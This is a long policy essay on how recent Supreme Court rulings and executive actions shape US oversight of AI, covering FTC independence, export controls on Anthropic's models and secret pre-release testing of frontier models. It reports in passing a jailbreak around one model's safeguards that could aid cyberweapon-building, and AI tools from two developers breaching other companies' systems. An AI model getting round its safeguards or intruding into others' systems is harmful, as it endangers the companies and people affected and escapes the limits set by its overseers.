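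This time the challenges went to the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court based in Ohio, which ruled after *Loper Bright*. Judge Richard Griffin wrote in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that the court could now "end the FCC's vacillations." The statute defines an information service as the "offering of a capability" for retrieving and using information, among other things. The FCC had argued that broadband providers merely carry data between customers and the companies that offer the information. Griffin reasoned that broadband gives customers that capability because they use it to retrieve films from Netflix or search results from Google.

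The FCC's best objection was that a telephone also lets people retrieve information, even though everyone agrees that telephone service is telecommunications. Griffin answered that a phone call carries speech the callers create, whereas the internet gives access to stored data. The distinction is reasonable, though it isn't obvious that Congress had it in mind. The D.C. Circuit had found both classifications permissible, which makes it hard to believe that the statute clearly requires one of them. But *Loper Bright* requires a court to choose even when the question is close.

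Griffin also had to explain why *Brand X* had not already decided the case, since Roberts had promised that earlier rulings would survive. He decided that the promise protects only the "specific agency action" that a court upheld. The Supreme Court had upheld the FCC's 2002 order, not a permanent classification of broadband. On this approach, old *Chevron* rulings give agencies less stability than they might appear to, because a court can interpret the statute anew when an agency issues a new rule on the same subject.

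The decision stopped the federal rules from changing with each president, but only by settling the dispute in favor of net neutrality's opponents. A future FCC that supports net neutrality cannot simply readopt the 2024 order in the Sixth Circuit. It might do better in another circuit, since challenges to an FCC order can begin in several appeals courts and a lottery often determines which one hears them all. In August 2025, four public interest groups declined to take the case to the Supreme Court. Andrew Jay Schwartzman, who advises one of them, said the ruling conflicted with those of two other circuits and that he expected to bring the issue back in a future case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025). Cambridge's *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* notes that state laws such as California's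 still apply.

### Who loses more, regulators or deregulators?

Many people expected *Loper Bright* to stop agencies from stretching old statutes to cover AI. The net neutrality ruling fits that prediction, because the FCC lost without *Chevron* when it tried to apply a framework designed for telephone companies to a newer industry.

Others argue that a fixed reading of a statute also binds an agency that wants to regulate less. The clearest example is *City of Columbus v. Kennedy* (August 2025), in which a federal judge in Maryland put on hold several parts of a Trump administration rule for the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. One part let insurers refuse new coverage to people who owed premiums on an old policy. The government had allowed this in 2017, stopped allowing it in 2022 and allowed it again in 2025. The act requires insurers to accept every individual who applies,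 and the judge concluded that the challengers would probably win. Under *Chevron*, officials could have tried to defend each reversal as another reasonable reading of the act. This preliminary ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts, but *McLaughlin* also removed the binding force of an agency reading that had favored business.

Agencies can also win without deference when they apply an old law to a new product. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held 7-2 that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits for building untraceable "ghost guns" at home. These kits became common decades after Congress passed the act. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the act's words, as a judge would probably do with "artificial" voices.

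Earlier studies of the lower courts suggest that agencies as a whole will lose more often without *Chevron*. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 39% when they gave no deference. Judges may have applied *Chevron* more readily in cases the agency deserved to win, in which case the gap exaggerates the doctrine's effect. The figures also don't show that regulators will lose more often than deregulators, since *Chevron* protected both.

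Judges' politics may also matter more now. Kagan cited a 2018 study by Barnett, Boyd and Walker, which found that *Chevron* had a "powerful constraining effect on partisanship in judicial decisionmaking." Roberts replied that judges naturally agree more when the test favors the agency. If judges' politics do now have more influence, the lottery that chooses an appeals court matters more too. Both studies cover the years before *Loper Bright*, so they can only suggest what will happen under it.

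The rulings so far better support the view that fixed readings of statutes bind both sides. Courts have rejected narrow readings as well as broad ones, and agencies can still apply old statutes to AI where the wording fits. The prediction that regulators will be worse off is most convincing for new, far-reaching duties, such as a requirement to test frontier models before release.

Deregulators still have a large practical advantage because they can usually act without asking a court to accept a new reading of the law, while a regulator that wants to impose a duty must eventually show that a statute allows it. *Loper Bright* therefore makes the meaning of AI-related law more durable but does little to sustain its enforcement.

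The CFPB's 2026 decision that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact would be a good test. A borrower rejected by an algorithm could sue and argue that the agency had misread the act, and the judge would not have to defer to the CFPB. But the act also gives a defense to lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. The borrower might therefore win on what the law means and still collect nothing for the period when the lender relied on the rule. Like the CFPB's reading, the FTC's narrow reading of Section 5 in Rytr does not bind the courts.

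### Major questions and open-weight models

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. A Sixth Circuit panel thought net neutrality was probably such a matter when it paused the FCC's order in August 2024. The judges who later struck down the order did not need the doctrine, because they had already found that the statute did not allow the order. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* treats this ruling as an example of how *Loper Bright* may make the doctrine less necessary.

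The Supreme Court applied similar skepticism to a president in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026). Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. The Court ruled 6-3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan and the other two liberal justices thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, and the dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. The decision is strong evidence that the Court will enforce limits on emergency powers against presidents of either party, but weaker evidence about how far the doctrine reaches.

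The ruling is a risk for any attempt to regulate AI through emergency or wartime powers. A president who used the Defense Production Act to require federal licenses for frontier models would be claiming a major new power under a 1950 law. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was more modest because it did not require permission to release a model, and no court decided whether the act supported it. Export controls on models have a firmer legal basis because they rest on a statute specifically about exports.

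Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, would be harder to restrict. A president could try to use IEEPA to ban Americans from downloading a foreign one, but the act forbids the president from regulating the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. In 2020, a federal judge relied partly on that exception to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. An opponent of the ban could argue that published weights are also information, since they are a list of numbers that anyone may copy and study. The government would answer that people run a model to get work done, so its weights are more like a machine than a book. Both arguments are plausible, and a president could not count on courts to defer to the government's reading. A ban on publishing weights within the United States would need authority other than IEEPA, which covers foreign transactions,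 and would face a First Amendment challenge.

### Older rules and in-house fines

*Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) gave companies more time to challenge regulations. The usual deadline for suing over a federal rule is six years. Many courts had counted from the date of the rule, but the Supreme Court held 6-3 that the six years start when the rule first injures the plaintiff. Corner Post, a truck stop that opened in 2018, could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees.

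A lending startup founded in 2026 could use the same reasoning to challenge a decades-old credit regulation that now governs its algorithm. Consumers could also bring a late challenge to a rule that weakened their protections, if it had only recently harmed them. Some statutes set shorter deadlines, as the Hobbs Act does for FCC orders. But under *McLaughlin*, a company that is sued can dispute the agency's reading of the statute even after the deadline. The justices relied on *Corner Post* in that decision too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025).

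In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6-3 that the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined $300,000 for fraud through an in-house judge, had a right to a jury trial in federal court. This changes little for the FTC's AI cases, because the FTC already has to go to court to obtain civil penalties. It would matter more to a new AI agency that hoped to fine developers itself for misleading people about safety. Having to go to court would slow the agency down, but court judgments would be harder for the next administration to cancel.

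### Should an AI agency get its own Chevron?

Some supporters of AI regulation want Congress to create an AI agency and write *Chevron*-like deference into its founding statute. Courts would then have to accept the agency's reasonable readings of that statute, even though they no longer owe other agencies that deference. A broader Democratic bill, the Stop Corporate Capture Act, would restore *Chevron* for agencies generally. Congress took a related step when it created the CFPB in 2010, telling courts to give the bureau's readings of consumer finance law the deference they would give if the bureau were the only agency applying that law.

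Congress can probably pass a law requiring courts to defer to an agency's interpretation, because Chief Justice Roberts based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress may write an exception to its own statute. But Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch argued in separate opinions that deference also conflicts with the Constitution. A court that agreed with them would strike the provision down, so it would be unwise to make the rest of the law depend on it.

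The best argument for the proposal is that AI changes too quickly for Congress to anticipate every problem. If a statute covered models with "dangerous capabilities," the agency could include a new kind of risk without waiting years for an amendment or for several appeals courts to agree. Its staff would probably also understand the technology better than most judges.

The proposal is a poor choice for durability, though. An agency could read "dangerous capabilities" broadly under one president and narrowly under the next, and courts would have to accept both readings. Net neutrality went through this cycle. Whether deference helped or damaged oversight would depend largely on whether the agency's leaders wanted oversight to be strong.

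An express delegation would provide much of the same flexibility with less risk. Congress could write the duty to test frontier models into the statute and let the agency define, by legislative rule, which models count. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect that kind of delegation. A new administration could still change the definition, but only through notice and comment and within any limits Congress had set. It could not eliminate the duty itself by reinterpreting the statute.

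Congress could also protect those rules from late legal challenges. The Clean Air Act requires companies to challenge many rules promptly and bars them from doing so later in enforcement cases. The justices in *McLaughlin* said that such provisions remain effective. An AI statute could copy the wording, so that a developer could not ignore a testing rule for years and dispute it only when the agency sued. But the same wording would also protect a later administration's weak rule from late challenges by critics and people it harmed, so it is worth including only if the statute sets a minimum that every rule must meet.

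## Can an agency still be independent of the president?

A federal agency that enforces the law against companies can no longer count on being independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that Congress may not stop a president from firing FTC commissioners at will. The same day, a different majority let the Federal Reserve keep its protection against such firings. The FTC's AI decisions had begun to follow the White House before the ruling, but the president can now lawfully fire a commissioner for resisting.

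### How Congress slowed change at the FTC

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. They serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1914 law let the president fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," a limit lawyers call for-cause removal protection.

Congress also staggered the terms. According to the FTC's *Commissioners, Chairwomen and Chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025), one term ends each September for five years in a row, and then none ends for two years. Two, three or four terms therefore end during a four-year presidency. A new president had to wait between eight and 32 months for the first term to end, and commissioners may stay on after that until a successor arrives. A president who inherited a 3-2 opposing majority needed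 to fill only one of those three seats to reverse it, but the first term to end might belong to an ally.

In practice, a new president's wait for a majority depended more on resignations than on when commissioners' terms expired. By custom, the outgoing chair leaves soon after the White House changes party. The table uses the FTC's dates to show this wait for each president since 1993 who succeeded one from the other party.

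| President | Took office | Own party's majority | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | January 1993 | Late 1997 | More than 4½ years |
| George W. Bush | January 2001 | June 2001 | 4½ months |
| Obama | January 2009 | April 2010 | 14½ months |
| Trump | January 2017 | May 2018 | 15 months |
| Biden | January 2021 | June 2021 | 5 months |
| Trump | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 months |

Clinton waited so long because two Republicans stayed until 1997 and another commissioner was an independent. Biden lost his majority for seven months after Rohit Chopra left in October 2021. Even without a majority, presidents had some influence from the start. Since 1950 they have chosen the chair from among the sitting commissioners, and the chair runs the agency day to day. A new chair could set priorities immediately but could not win a party-line vote until the majority changed.

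### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

On March 18, 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The dismissals gave Republicans a majority about four weeks earlier than they would otherwise have had one, since a third Republican, Mark Meador, joined on April 16. The more lasting effect was to leave the commission with no Democrats.

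Slaughter sued, and precedent directly supported her. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into Humphrey's term. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress and the courts with "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work and exercised no executive power, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

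A district judge ordered that Slaughter be reinstated in July 2025, and a divided appeals court refused to suspend the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the appeals court considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. In September, the Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case itself, which kept Slaughter out of office until the Court ruled.

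Chief Justice John Roberts began his majority opinion with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. One person cannot carry out every law, so the president must work through other officials. If the president cannot fire them, Roberts reasoned, they can use his power against his wishes, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible. Roberts found the same principle in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress created the first departments, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld a president's right to fire a postmaster.

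Roberts then had to show that the FTC exercises executive power. Under about 80 statutes, it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. Slaughter did not argue otherwise, and the Court had acknowledged in 1988 that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. *Humphrey's Executor* therefore depended on a description of the agency that hardly anyone still defended, and Roberts overruled whatever remained of the decision.

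Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution mentions removing officials only by impeachment. Alexander Hamilton wrote during the ratification debate that a president would need the Senate's consent to remove officers. Congress had been creating commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted the practice. She quoted the FTC's founders as wanting "a continuous policy" that did not depend on who was in the White House. She also argued that the other safeguards rely on for-cause protection, since a president who can fire commissioners at will can cut short their terms and remove everyone from the other party.

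Roberts's description of what the FTC does is well supported. It is much less clear that the Constitution requires that the president be able to remove its leaders at will, because the text does not say so and the founders disagreed.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

Trump had also tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, Roberts and four other justices let her stay while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Trump had not given her the notice and hearing that the Federal Reserve Act requires. The majority did not decide whether he had sufficient cause to fire her.

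It did uphold the protection itself, on historical grounds. The First and Second Banks of the United States had influenced the early republic's money supply without being fully under the president's control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between this reasoning and *Slaughter*. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked why only monetary policy deserved such treatment.

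The exception would probably not help a new AI regulator. No early American institution did comparable work, and an agency that wrote rules for developers and sued them would be using the powers that the Court called executive in *Slaughter*.

### What changes for AI enforcement

The ruling makes the FTC much easier to take over, though it did not cancel any AI order or change Section 5. A new president can now dismiss every commissioner on the first day. Rebuilding the commission takes longer because the Senate must confirm replacements. In June 2026 the FTC had two members, both Republicans, whose terms run until September 2030 and September 2031. A Democrat who became president in January 2029 could fire both, but then nobody could vote on cases until new commissioners arrived. Biden had an ally on the commission to promote to chair in 2021, but the new president would not have one unless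 Trump appoints a Democrat before then.

Such an appointment looks unlikely. In March 2025, Trump's press secretary answered "No" when asked whether he would name Democrats to independent commissions (The Washington Times, 2025). The law does not require him to name any, since it only limits how many seats one party may hold, and he can leave the others empty. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* found that nearly 40% of the federal boards with party-balance rules had no Democratic members.

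Without commissioners from the opposing party, there may be no more dissents like the two in Rytr. Members of a one-party commission can still disagree, but they have less reason to do so publicly when the president can fire them. Without public dissents, companies will find it harder to guess which of today's orders a later commission might undo.

The White House can also influence individual cases more directly. The FTC's two remaining members cited the president's AI Action Plan when they set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, six months before the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The ruling confirmed a change that was already under way and made it certain that a president may fire a commissioner who refuses to follow such a plan. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, depends on commissioners whom the president can dismiss for pursuing it too hard or not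 hard enough.

The dismissals may have mattered more to Rytr than the ruling did. Melissa Holyoak, one of the three Republicans, left the commission on November 17, 2025. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been there in December, the vote would probably have tied 2-2, because both had supported the original order. A tie would have left Rytr's ban in place. But the Republicans could have voted before Holyoak left or waited for another appointee, so keeping Slaughter and Bedoya would probably have only delayed the reversal.

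Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried about how much power the president had gained across the government. He wrote that a company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a new rule or a prosecution from another. A 2025 executive order had already extended White House review of regulations to many independent agencies.

### Accountable to voters, or changing with every election?

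Supporters of direct presidential control argue that an elected official should answer for how an agency uses its power. Roberts wrote that when officials use it badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* gives the example of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company that the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued for four years over an alleged product hazard. The agency's own judge sided with the company. The commission erased the judge's ruling so that other companies could not rely on it, then dropped the case.

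This argument works well for broad policy. If voters elect a president who promised to regulate AI more strictly, or less, it is hard to justify making that president wait 15 months for a majority at the FTC. The argument is weaker for individual cases, since very few people will choose a president because of a settlement with an AI writing service. An election is therefore a poor check on a president who wants to punish one AI company or spare another.

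Critics expect enforcement to swing more sharply after each election. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy may become more volatile and that the White House may have more direct influence over the FTC's consumer protection work. ProMarket's *Agency Independence* describes research by Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, who found that stock markets value insulating agencies from the president. This suggests that investors value stability, and companies deciding whether to build expensive AI testing programs probably value it too.

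Both sides may overstate how independent these agencies were. Sotomayor herself pointed out that the FTC's priorities shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. *The independent agency myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) concluded that such agencies are "not particularly expert, influential, or independent." Devins's more recent *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* argues that Congress had largely accepted presidential control whatever the Court decided.

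But the past may be a poor guide. A study by Cree Jones, Tyler Lindley and Thomas Smith, reported in ProMarket, found that limits on removal historically had surprisingly little effect but have become far more important as the parties have polarized. If they are right, the FTC lost its protection just as it was becoming more important. The CFPB, whose director lost for-cause protection in a 2020 Supreme Court decision, is an extreme example of how far an agency can swing.

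### What Congress can still require

*Slaughter* limits how Congress can protect an agency's leaders from removal, but Congress still decides what the agency must do and how. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The table lists the main options, with examples of how Congress could apply them to AI.

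| Option | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duties | Require the FTC to investigate serious AI incidents or write a rule by a deadline | Somebody with a right to sue may have to force a reluctant agency to act |
| Reporting | Make the FTC publish its evidence and reasons when it cancels an order | Publicity alone does not restore the order |
| Funding rules | Reserve money for AI cases | Congress has to keep renewing them |
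| Court review | Require a judge's approval before the FTC cancels an order | A judge may hear from nobody who opposes the request |
| Quorums and supermajority votes | Require four votes to cancel an order | The agency may be unable to act at all |
| Senate confirmation | Refuse nominees who will not commit to enforcing the law | Seats stay empty |

A supermajority rule would come closest to replacing what the FTC has lost, but only if it required votes from four of the five seats. A president would then need at least one vote from outside the party to cancel an AI order, and firing the opposition would only make that harder. If the rule instead required four-fifths of the sitting commissioners, two Republicans serving alone could still meet it. Congress could apply the rule only to cancellations, so that it did not also block new cases.

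The president could veto any of these laws. Congress gave agencies their powers by simple majorities, but a president who now controls those powers has a strong reason to veto a bill that takes some back, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch described this as a ratchet. Congress has the most leverage over spending, because agencies cannot operate for long without new money.

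The Court left open whether judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection against removal. It also did not say whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and ordinary civil servants. The law firm Jones Day expects lawyers to argue that it cannot (*SCOTUS except for Federal Reserve Board for-cause removal provisions governing independent agencies*, 2026). Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad," although older precedents still protect federal workers.

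The answer matters for AI because career investigators and technologists build the cases that commissioners vote on. A new president can replace five commissioners as fast as the Senate will confirm their successors, but replacing a team that knows how to examine a company's training data or test its safety claims would take much longer.

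## Can oversight of frontier models tighten without a statute?

Federal control over frontier models tightened sharply in 2026 without any new law. President Trump had revoked the reporting duties Biden imposed on his own first day in office. In June 2026 he ordered a scheme for examining new models before release, and within weeks his officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. They relied on an executive order, export law and informal requests. A president can drop such measures as quickly as he adopts them, but the next president inherits the powers behind them.

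### A testing office under two presidents

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would study the models' risks and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

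The Biden administration had set up the institute after Executive Order 14110, and NIST presented the agreements as building on that order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this did not end the agreements, because each was a memorandum of understanding between the institute and a company.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would now focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that burdened American technology. The office stayed within NIST and could still sign voluntary testing agreements.

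CAISI signed three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the first two to fit the AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, to let testers see what the underlying model could do. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

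Access therefore survived a change of party and then expanded, though its purpose narrowed from AI safety in general to national security. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. Testing continued internally, as procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman noted in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). The pause did not break the original agreements because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, they had never provided for public transparency.

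This voluntary testing is the best example so far of an AI safeguard outlasting the administration that created it. A likely reason is that everyone involved still wanted it. The companies got expert testing and a friendly relationship with the government, and officials learned what the models could do. The 40 evaluations are weaker evidence that testing made models safer, since NIST did not report how often companies delayed or changed a model in response to the results.

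### The order of June 2

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to look for flaws in software. The White House then drafted an order on frontier models. Technology executives were invited to a signing ceremony, but the White House canceled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders. Twelve days later, Tillipman recounts, Trump signed a version that cut the government's time with each model from 90 days to 30.

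Executive Order 14409 sets out a voluntary process, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model."
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners."
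3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, not to the public. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) warns that the government and a developer could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

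Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. This keeps officials from treating Section 3 as a source of licensing power but does not bar them from using powers that Congress granted elsewhere. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer that objected to the NSA's decision would need another legal basis for a lawsuit.

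Trump's order cited no particular statute, so he could only ask companies to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. Tillipman suggests they did so partly because they expected to help write the terms, and because a voluntary scheme was their best argument against a compulsory one.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could no longer let any foreign national use them without a license, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, it shut both models down for everyone.

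Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky.

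The department began easing the controls on June 26. Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Commerce lifted the controls completely on June 30, after 18 days. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

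Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. Such letters take effect immediately and normally stay secret. Just Security noted that they were not new but that none had been this broad.

The legal basis for the restriction was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had restricted people from every country but cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including China and Russia. Commerce also cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

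Even if the act covers the models, Commerce had to show that using one counts as an export. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

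The department's best reply is that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In a process called distillation, a foreign laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release of that code.

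Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible on a different theory. A model's instructions for a cyberattack might be controlled technology, and a ban on all foreign use might be justified if Anthropic's filters could not block those instructions. But the letter restricted the models, not particular outputs. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use.

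The administration had also discarded a clearer basis for controlling model weights when it rescinded Biden's AI diffusion rule. Even that rule would not have settled whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question was an export.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have had to accept the Commerce Department's reading of "export," and might have asked for clearer authority from Congress under the major questions doctrine. But the export act is largely exempt from review under the Administrative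 Procedure Act, so Legion would have had to argue that Commerce had gone beyond its statute altogether or had violated the Constitution. An order that lasts 18 days is also likely to end before a judge can rule on it.

### OpenAI's delay and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials had issued no public order, so OpenAI and its customers had no formal decision to challenge.

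The administration finished the framework for Executive Order 14409 by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

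Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts Protect Democracy summarized in its court filing. The framework reportedly covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either term. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log all access, and even the developer's employees would face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. Open models are exempt, and the framework places no limits on them after release.

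That exemption is a large gap. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy, so the government has more reason to test it before release than a closed model, which its developer can switch off. But the government has less influence over developers of open models, because they are often foreign or give their work away.

On September 1, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, sued for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It argued that each time a release was reviewed under secret rules, the public lost the chance to examine that release in time. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that nobody outside the process knew, including which models the framework covered.

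### Why a company might not refuse

The government's treatment of Anthropic in February and March 2026 gave other developers a reason to cooperate. After a dispute about how the military could use the company's AI, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

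The courts gave Anthropic mixed results at first. One temporarily blocked both the designation and the ban, Tillipman notes. Another refused in April to suspend a Defense Department declaration against the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, that court weighed financial harm to one firm against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The government later produced the official record justifying its actions, which a federal judge called "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

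A company can win such a case and still lose business while it waits. Other developers could see before the litigation ended that a quarrel with the government was expensive. That pressure makes a voluntary scheme more likely to work, but how well it works then depends on how willing a president is to punish companies.

### How buying AI can regulate it

Tillipman argues that federal purchasing can turn a voluntary standard into a requirement without the government having to threaten anyone. She describes three ways this can happen.

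Congress can set a purchasing standard by law. For example, it required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and many companies then found it cheaper to sell one accessible product to everyone than to make two versions.

A president can also act through purchasing rules. Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" led to a White House budget office memo, which the Energy Department turned into a contract clause. Contractors must impose the same terms on their subcontractors, and a contractor that violates the clause can lose its contract.

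The least visible way to tighten oversight is through procurement, which needs no general rule. An agency buying an AI system can give bidders credit for having taken part in the government's review. Participation is then formally optional, but a bidder that skipped the review may lose to one that took part. Later the agency can make participation a condition of bidding. Main contractors may demand the same from their suppliers, so a developer could face the requirement without signing a federal contract.

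Agency buyers have a practical reason to favor companies that take part, since few of them can test a frontier model's hacking ability themselves. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Skadden warned clients that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning contracts, even though the order has no penalties for staying out.

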